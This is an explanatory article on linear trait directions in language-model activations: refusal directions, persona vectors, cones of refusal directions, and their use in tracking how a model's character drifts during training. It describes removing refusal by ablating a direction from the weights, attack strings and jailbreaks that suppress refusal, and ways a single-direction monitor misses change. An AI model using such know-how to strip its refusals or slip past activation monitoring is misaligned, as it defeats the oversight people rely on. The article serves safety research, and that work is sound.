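# Linear trait directions in activations as evidence on how AI character changes

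## What is a trait direction, and what claim rests on it?

A trait direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which they differ depending on whether the model is expressing a trait. Researchers have extracted such directions for refusing harmful requests, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of what is true), "evil", honesty, power-seeking and several other traits. Adding a trait direction to a model's activations can change how the model behaves. Researchers can also measure how far a model lies along the direction and track that number during training. These measurements bear on a dispute about AI risk, over whether the character of AI systems changes gradually enough for people to notice a turn for the worse in time to act.

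In this dispute, "character" means a model's dispositions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines a disposition as a stable tendency to behave in a particular way, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and calls any change in these tendencies disposition drift. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a persona such as "evil" as a behavioural disposition, specified by a description in ordinary language and a rubric for scoring responses. Both definitions concern what a model does, so it is a further empirical claim that a disposition also has a direction inside the model.

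Tracking a disposition by asking the model many questions and grading the answers is slow and noisy. In Kaplan's example, a misalignment rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning, but the model answers differently each time and the AI judge makes mistakes, so nobody can tell whether anything changed without an error analysis. Reading activations takes one pass through the model per prompt and needs no judge, but it requires access to the activations, which people who can only query the model through an API don't have.

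### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The four main models in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) have seven to nine billion weights each, and each of their activations contains roughly 3,600 to 4,100 numbers.

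Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as in the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

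Here x is the token's activation at the start of the layer, and x_next is its activation at the start of the next. Attention also takes in the vectors of earlier tokens. Researchers call the token's running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers, which every later layer takes as input and adds to.

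They also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model would behave identically. So there is no particular reason to expect the 1,207th number in an activation to mean anything by itself. Researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers.

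### Extracting a direction

The usual method is the difference in means. Take one set of examples with the trait and a contrasting set without it, record the activations on both at the same layer, average each set, and subtract:

r = m₊ − m₋, and d = r / ‖r‖

where m₊ is the average activation with the trait, m₋ the average without it, and ‖r‖ the length of r. Dividing by the length gives the unit direction d.

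What a trait direction captures depends on the contrast used to compute it, and methods also differ in when they read the activations. The refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues average over 128 of each and read the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the model starts its answer. A persona vector comes from contrasting responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompt the model once to show a trait and once to suppress it, have a judge model discard responses that are incoherent or fail to do what the prompt asked, and average the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses. Nghiem and colleagues combine 30 questions with five system prompts that embody a trait and five that contradict it, and read the last token of the input, before the model has written anything.

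Any systematic difference between the two sets will end up in r, whether or not it has to do with the trait. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, illustrate the same problem for linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to activations. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and vocabulary too. One safeguard is to test how candidate directions affect behaviour. Arditi and colleagues compute a vector for every layer and every token position in the range, then keep the one that best switches refusal on and off in validation examples while disturbing other behaviour least. Nghiem and colleagues choose their layer by a similar test. The chosen direction has then already shown some effect on behaviour, which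 averaging alone would not guarantee.

### Measuring and intervening

A model's position along a direction is its projection, the dot product of an activation with the unit direction:

s = h · d

To follow a model through training, researchers take this reading at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only a low-rank addition BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so that a layer computes W₀x + BAx.

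Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint k, average the activations, project the average on each of seven trait directions, and subtract the reading from before fine-tuning:

Δs(k) = h̄(k) · d − h̄(0) · d

They extract the seven directions once, from the model before fine-tuning, and use them as a fixed coordinate system. The raw numbers mean little across models because the length of a typical activation varies about 80-fold among the models they studied, so they divide by that length before comparing.

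Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two directions runs from 1 when they are the same, through 0 when they are perpendicular, to −1 when they are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Unrelated trait directions would therefore have a cosine near zero, and a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance. Trait directions in one model are often related. Nghiem and colleagues found cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 between their desirable and undesirable traits, so movement along one axis partly shows up on the others.

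Projection and cosine only observe. Two interventions test whether a direction does anything. Steering adds a multiple c of the direction to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + c r

Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a version that adds c μ d, where μ is the average length of an activation in the model they are steering. The same c then means the same relative push at every checkpoint, even though activations change in size a good deal over pretraining. Ablation removes the component along the direction:

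h′ = h − (h · d) d

Ablation sets the projection onto the direction to zero, so no later computation can use the direction at that point. Arditi and colleagues ablate the direction at every layer and token. Steering tests whether pushing along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour disappears without the direction, which would mean the model normally relies on it.

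### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two numbers. A model's average activation is (4, 3) on examples with some trait and (1, −1) on examples without it. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose training moves the model's activation on neutral prompts from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The projection rises from 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 to 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, so by this measure the model has moved toward the trait. Steering the original activation by the full difference vector would give (5, 5), with a projection of 7.0. Ablating the direction from the original activation would give (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of zero.

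Suppose next that someone extracts the direction again from the later checkpoint and gets (1, 0). Its cosine with the old direction is 0.6, so the direction has rotated by about 53 degrees. The activations that go with the trait have changed, and the old direction is now only a rough guide to them.

Finally, suppose training moves the activation from (2, 1) to (6, −2) instead. It travels a distance of 5, much farther than before, but its projection on the old direction is still 0.6 × 6 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.0, so a monitor that measures only this direction would show no change.

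| Movement of the activation | Distance | Projection on old direction (0.6, 0.8) | Projection on new direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) to (3, 2) | 1.4 | 2.0 to 3.4 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| (2, 1) to (6, −2) | 5.0 | 2.0 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 6.0 |

The last column shows how rotation and blind spots can combine. If the trait's direction has rotated to (1, 0), the movement that the old direction missed entirely is a large movement toward the trait. With thousands of dimensions, this can happen in far more ways, because a single direction misses all movement perpendicular to it. Whether real training often produces such movement is an empirical question.

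### The linear representation hypothesis

Trait directions are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park and colleagues noted that people use the phrase in at least three senses. The first is that pairs of words differing only in one concept differ by parallel vectors. For gender, "queen" minus "king" would be parallel to "woman" minus "man". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Trait directions draw on all three senses. Taking a difference in means assumes something like parallel differences, projection is a linear measurement, and steering intervenes by adding a vector.

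Park and colleagues proved that the three are connected under certain conditions. If the output-word vectors for pairs like "king" and "queen" all differ in the same direction, then the log odds of one word against the other are a linear function of the activation, with that direction supplying the coefficients. Adding a companion vector to the activation then raises the probability of the target concept without shifting concepts that can vary independently of it. The proof covers the last layer, where the model converts activations into word probabilities. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the theorems do not apply, and that this has no settled explanation. Trait directions usually come from intermediate layers, so the case for them is experimental.

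The cosine between two directions depends on the coordinates of the activation space. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch the space of activations at the last layer, which changes the angles between vectors, and adjust the output-word vectors so that every word probability stays the same. Training therefore does not single out the ordinary dot product as the correct way to compare two concepts, and they propose a different inner product under which independent concepts are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more generally that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The problem is milder for checkpoints of one training run than for separately trained models, because each checkpoint inherits its coordinates from the one before. Still, a cosine of 0.6 does not by itself show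 how much of a trait's function has carried over.

The hypothesis is false in its strong form, which holds that all features a model uses are linear directions. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak form holds that some features are linear. It is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be classed as one of the features that aren't. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the strong form, but adds that many features are approximately linear over a useful range. One reason to expect this is that neural networks rely heavily on linear maps, which handle directions easily. Another is that models repeatedly rescale their activations, which favours information that is preserved when their length changes.

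Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can be tested only for one feature at a time, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. By the same reasoning, a good direction for refusal in one model is weak evidence about sycophancy in that model or refusal in another. A failed search for a direction may mean only that the researchers' categories of behaviour don't match the features the model represents.

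Their other distinction matters more for tracking, because a probe can read a feature from the activations even if the model doesn't use that feature to produce its output. The direction for an unused feature could drift a long way during training with no noticeable effect. Steering and ablation test whether the model uses a direction by changing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes.

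### The continuity argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects, in the 2025 post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and the discussion beneath it, that the book divides the future too sharply into a before and an after. Barak expects a long sequence of increasingly capable models. In Barak's view, a tendency to act covertly or pursue the wrong goals might grow, shrink or stay level from one generation to the next, but it would change continuously, and people could observe it well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

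Barak's evidence is behaviour, mostly failures in real use that get larger as models do. Trait directions promise something finer, a reading of the disposition itself at any point in training. The argument for relying on them runs as follows:

1. Traits have directions in a model's activations.
2. Those directions persist through training.
3. A model's position along them moves gradually.
4. That position tracks behaviour.
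5. People who monitor the position can therefore see changes of character coming.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A trait might have a usable direction in one model but not in the next. The direction may also rotate, as in the two-dimensional example. Nghiem and colleagues fix their axes before fine-tuning, so their method depends on the rotation staying small. Moskvoretskii and colleagues instead extract the direction afresh at different checkpoints and compare the results, which directly tests whether it persists.

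The link from position to behaviour is the most open to doubt. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice with a growing share of harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, internal readings and behaviour moved together. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, the readings moved steadily with the share of harmful advice, but the answers barely shifted until that share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers followed the readings closely. This can count as a failure of the position to track behaviour if "behaviour" means what a model does in its usual settings. If it means what the model would do in other settings, the result can count as detecting a disposition that reasoning had kept out of the answers.

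The conclusion also depends on timing. The projection gives advance warning only if it changes before the behaviour does, early enough to leave time to respond. If both change at the same time, the projection is still useful as a low-effort substitute for behavioural tests.

Some gradual movement follows from how training works. Full fine-tuning changes the weights a little at each gradient step, and a LoRA run starts with B at zero, so it begins exactly at the original model and moves away in small increments. This would be equally true of a model whose character was about to change for the worse, so what matters to the dispute is how much behaviour can change between two measurements. That depends on how often people measure and on how sharply behaviour responds to a small internal change, which could be very sharply near a threshold. The intervals between measurements differ enormously.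 Nghiem and colleagues measure every 10 training steps, Moskvoretskii and colleagues sample 17 checkpoints over a model's whole pretraining, and Barak compares one generation of models with the next. A change spread over a few hundred steps would look smooth in the first case and could fall entirely between two measurements in the others.

The opposing worry is that even a smooth record may not apply to later conditions. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Measurements from before that point would then describe the system under conditions that no longer hold. According to one reply to Barak's post, findings from the earlier situation must still generalise to the later one even if the change between them is continuous.

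## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

The evidence for a single controlling direction is stronger for refusal than for any other trait. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they selected one difference-in-means vector and tested its causal effect in two ways. Ablating the direction throughout the model largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the vector at a single layer made the model refuse harmless ones.

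Ablating the direction barely changed scores on standard benchmarks, apart from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues also showed that anyone who has a model's weights can make the change permanent, which disables refusal and leaves most other abilities intact. Attackers sometimes get past refusal without editing the model, by appending strings of odd-looking text to a request, and these strings turned out to work partly by suppressing the same direction.

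Later experiments have mostly reproduced these results, but they conflict with many readers' conclusion that refusal amounts to one number inside the model.

### Controlling a behaviour and reading it

To say that one direction is enough to control refusal is to say that pushing activations along it produces refusal and removing it prevents refusal. To say that refusal is one-dimensional is to say something stronger, that the chance of refusal depends on the activation h only through its projection on one direction d:

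P(refuse | h) = g(h · d)

where g is some increasing function. If this holds, two activations with the same projection carry the same chance of refusal, however much they differ in every other respect.

A direction can pass both causal tests without meeting the stronger condition. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a model refuses whenever the first is above 2 and the second is above 1. Harmful requests are at (4, 2) and harmless ones at (0, 2). Adding 4 to the first number makes the model refuse harmless requests, and setting it to zero makes the model answer harmful ones, so the first axis controls refusal by the tests of Arditi and colleagues. Now suppose fine-tuning moves harmful requests to (4, 0). The model answers them all, even though their projection on the first axis is still 4.

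The weaker claim is enough for switching refusal on or off, but tracking refusal through training by reading a projection requires the stronger one or something close to it. For example, tracking would work if refusal depended on a few known directions and the tracker read them all, or if everything else that refusal depends on stayed roughly constant during training. Steering and ablation experiments don't directly test whether any of these conditions holds, because they move activations only along the chosen direction.

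Finding a second vector that steers refusal does not prove that refusal has a second dimension. Even if refusal depended only on the projection onto a single direction d, many different vectors would steer it. Adding c times a vector r changes the projection by c (r · d), so any r that points even partly along d would produce refusal if c were large enough.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones, while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, these directions worked about as well as the difference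 in means when ablated and better on average when subtracted. The directions also cut the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average. So the difference in means is one of several usable refusal directions, and others have fewer side effects.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular and every direction in the set controls refusal. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push against refusal. To check a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the worst sampled directions became much weaker as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps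 because their activations have more room for separate directions.

A cone alone does not rule out a single underlying projection, since perpendicular vectors can each point partly along the same d. Wollschläger and colleagues' test of independence is better evidence for several mechanisms. They found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions made the activations line up less with the other in later layers, so they added a stricter requirement that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement and still controlled refusal, though each was less effective than the one found before it.

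In Gemma 2 2B, each independent direction added to the ablation raised the harmful-compliance rate further, and ablating four together raised it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ordinary text can also affect these directions. An attack string optimised to suppress one of them got past refusal 36% of the time. However, all the searches used the same target answers, which were generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of answer. Training could also weaken one contribution to refusal while the projection on another stays the same, so a tracker that measures only the second could miss the change.

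### Refusals of different kinds

These experiments used harmful requests. Models also refuse when a question is incomplete, when they cannot do what the user asks, or when a harmless question looks dangerous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling error does not explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines above 0.95. The safety categories clustered together, separately from refusals over missing information or abilities.

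If the baseline were random directions in thousands of dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 would indicate that two directions have a lot in common. It is weaker evidence at the tokens just before the answer, where Joad and colleagues took their readings. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at this point in four other models vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In three of those models, the cosine that unrelated directions exceed 5% of the time was between 0.41 and 0.51. The effects of the directions are therefore stronger evidence for a shared component than the angles between them.

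Joad and colleagues tested this on 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusal to at least 92% on both. They describe the result as a single control knob. At these strengths, though, the model refuses almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see. The directions for non-safety refusals also took effect somewhat more gradually. The one clear exception was Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left its refusal rate at about 50%, where it had started.

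Removing a direction gave much less uniform results. The table covers the harmful prompts that each model originally refused and shows how many of them the model stopped refusing after ablation. It includes results for four of the 11 directions and for one computed from a mixture of all the categories.

| Direction that Joad and colleagues removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
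| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Over-refusal of harmless requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In another of their tests, removing the safety direction did eliminate most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up. In both tests, however, removing one category's direction did not eliminate refusal in general.

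Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shared core with additions specific to each category. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active when the model refused a harmful request than when it answered a harmless one. A small set of features ranked highly across categories. A larger set appeared in only one or a few categories, such as features for confused replies or legal disclaimers. Steering with a category's top ten features also produced refusal, while steering with random features had much weaker effects.

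Such a structure would make refusal easy to add and hard to remove. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared component and a category-specific one, all perpendicular to one another and each of length 0.71. Any two categories then have a cosine of 0.5, about what Joad and colleagues measured. Steering along any category's direction pushes equally hard along the shared direction. But if an activation lies along the shared direction, ablating one category's direction removes only half of the shared component. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels the category-specific parts. The average has a cosine of 0.96 with the shared direction, so ablating it leaves only about 8% of the shared component. The real features are surely less tidy, but this model reproduces both halves of the result.

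The category-specific parts also affect how the model refuses. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every response they graded cited the model's limits as an AI. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that it did not understand. In Llama, the first direction led more often to refusals on safety grounds, so a direction's effect on refusal style varies by model.

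Different categories also tend to concern different topics, which could make their directions differ. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled for this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. For example, a set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person and that of a real private individual. At the layer where the two refusal directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, higher than most of those between Joad and colleagues' categories.

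Son and colleagues also report that each unit direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction and 0.32 to 0.39 perpendicular to it. These figures add no evidence, because the common direction is defined as halfway between the two and the figures therefore follow from the cosines. Their transfer test does add evidence. A probe that they trained to recognise safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They describe refusal as a shared commitment to decline, with the grounds for declining becoming distinct mainly in later layers.

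Refusing on instruction seems to work differently from refusing for safety. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably induces and suppresses it, beyond which further directions add little. For safety refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, it was one, and any of several distinct directions worked. When the researchers told the models to refuse every request, even harmless ones, removing the safety directions had little effect on these refusals. Directions computed from refusing and cooperative answers to the same harmless questions didn't give reliable control either, even when five were used together. Ablating them failed to suppress refusal in Llama, while in Qwen it disrupted refusal but also made the text incoherent.

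Steering dimensionality measures control, so even a value of one doesn't make refusal one-dimensional in the sense a tracker needs. The failure with five directions is also specific to the three extraction methods that Wang and colleagues tried, and an optimised search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might do better. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that explaining 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more directions for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse than for harmful ones. Some of that variation may be unrelated to whether the model refuses.

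### Recognising harm and refusing

The refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent either the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal, which usually occur together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) separated the two by using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

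Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, they resembled other accepted requests. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. The cosine between these directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

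To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, researchers asked models whether a given request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the models usually answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", as if it simply favoured negative replies.

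That last result raises doubt about what the refusal direction represents. Commenting on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the experiment might show the direction failing to produce a real refusal. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting the words that models use to refuse, and left open whether models represent the act of declining itself.

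Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusal, suppressed the refusal signal while the request still registered internally as harmful. The harmfulness signal also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This stability makes it a good basis for a filter. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, a detector built on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to spot unsafe content. The stability also makes the signal a poor measure of disposition, because it would hardly have changed as the model went from refusing harmful requests to carrying them out.

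Moral judgement also appears to be separate from refusal in OLMo-3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's refusal direction with a direction that distinguishes approving from disapproving moral verdicts, and the cosine between them was 0.10. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusal on the test prompts from 25% to zero but barely changed a score for moral judgement, which was 0.73 compared with 0.75 before. Transplanting parts of the activations between matched requests showed that refusal in this model responds to a narrow signal of harm and depends little on the broader moral content that shapes its verdicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did respond to broader moral content. A falling projection on the refusal direction could therefore indicate a change in moral judgement in one model but not in another.

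Readings also depend on question format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording questions on dangerous topics as multiple choice cut the cosine between Llama 3.1 8B's activations and its refusal direction to about a third, and the model almost never refused. The reading and the refusal rate fell together, but anyone who changed the question format between checkpoints would measure a large shift even if the model had not changed.

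### Why refusal is so concentrated

If so many kinds of refusal share a core, part of the cause may be that refusals in training data tend to open with the same few phrases. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of OLMo-2 1B, traced the refusal direction to the training signal from the first token of these replies. Repetitive openings concentrated both the gradients and the changes in activations in a few directions. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings could spread the changes over more directions and make refusal harder to remove by ablation.

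The evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that refusal depends on a single direction partly because of how developers have trained models to refuse. Developers have a reason to change this training, since refusal that depends on one direction is easy to remove. A model trained on more varied refusals would be harder to tamper with, and a projection on any one direction would probably capture less of its tendency to refuse.

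## Do sycophancy, evil and other traits have directions?

Researchers can compute vectors that steer a model toward sycophancy, "evil" or any of dozens of other traits. There is less evidence that such a vector measures the trait, or that the trait is a single thing inside the model. Much of the evidence on sycophancy suggests that it is several separate things.

Researchers can find a refusal direction by comparing the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. Ordinary requests don't make a well-behaved model act evil, so to find an evil direction, researchers have to create the contrast by telling the model to play an evil character.

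### The persona-vector method

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and later users of the method describe it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. A researcher names a trait and describes it in a sentence.
2. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other telling it to avoid the trait.
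3. The model answers the same questions under both prompts. One question for "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
4. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher drops answers that did not do what the prompt asked.
5. The researcher takes the difference in means between the two sets of remaining answers, at each layer.
6. The researcher steers the model with the resulting vectors and keeps the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

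These methods use little data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generate 100 answers per persona, from 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, use 50 moral dilemmas with five prompts in each direction. They keep a pair of answers only if the judge scores the one meant to show the trait at least 50 and the other below 50.

The filtering makes the vector depend on what the judge counts as the trait. The vector also describes how activations change when a model follows an instruction to play a role. They may not change in the same way when training alters the model's character, and the method's most ambitious uses depend on whether they do.

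Lambert describes three such uses. Projecting the last token of a prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. Before fine-tuning, researchers can measure how far each training example departs from the base model along the vector and flag those likely to shift the model's persona, including some that ordinary content filters miss. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that fitting the data doesn't require the weights to move in that direction, and remove it afterwards.

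*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) goes beyond prediction, claiming that work on persona vectors explains why narrow fine-tuning can push a model into a broadly evil persona. That explanation requires fine-tuning to act through the vector's direction. This is much harder to establish than a correlation between the vector and whatever fine-tuning changes, which is enough for prediction.

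### An audit of 53 traits

Most studies of persona vectors cover a handful of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points with steering. A trait was intractable if it started below 70 and gained less than 10, or if the model never produced usable examples of it.

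| Traits that Zeng and colleagues tested | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character and style (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with "evil" not extracted |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic work (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering worked on 28 of the 53 traits in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues report the largest gains for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, but only hyperbole was among the top five traits in both models. The natural traits were mostly ones people would want in an assistant, such as being resourceful, patient or ethical. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six natural clinician traits were among the desirable ones.

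*PERSONA* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with vectors for the Big Five personality traits. Steering could make the model only slightly more dependable, since it was already dependable, and even strong steering did little to make it self-interested.

The label "natural" doesn't show whether a trait has a direction. A trait that scores 95 before steering can gain at most 5 points, so the obvious test of its vector is to subtract it and see whether the trait weakens. Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Their labels also depend largely on behaviour before steering. A quick screen that used only the unsteered score and a check of whether the model would produce examples at all matched the full results for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss.

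They also did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. This matters most for a trait like hallucination, because almost any disturbance to a model's activations might make it less accurate. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran random and shuffled controls in OLMo-3 7B for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, so the evidence that those four traits have directions is stronger.

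### When a model will not act evil

The method failed on "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write examples when the word appeared in its system prompt. Without those examples, the method could not compute the difference between the two sides of the contrast.

Zeng and colleagues used a public fine-tuned version of the same model, in which completing the task takes priority over honesty and consent. This version averaged 56 out of 100 for evil when told to be evil and 4 when told not to be. They computed the vector from its answers and added it to the original model. At the best setting, this raised the original model's average evil score to 62. The scores had a spread of 44 points around that average, so most must have been near 0 or 100. Where the model still refused, it did so in its written reasoning, which began to move toward harmful content and then returned to policy.

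So a failure to extract a direction is weak evidence that a model lacks one. The standard method is also less likely to find a direction in a model that safety training has made more reluctant to act evil, which makes such a model harder to monitor. Using a vector from a less safe related model solves this problem only if such a model exists and its activations still correspond to the original model's.

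### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 character archetypes, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, instead of starting with chosen traits. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, had a judge check whether the model had taken on the role, and averaged the activations over the successful answers. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

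The main component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge of the range on this component but well inside it on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over role-playing answers. Its cosine similarity with the main component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

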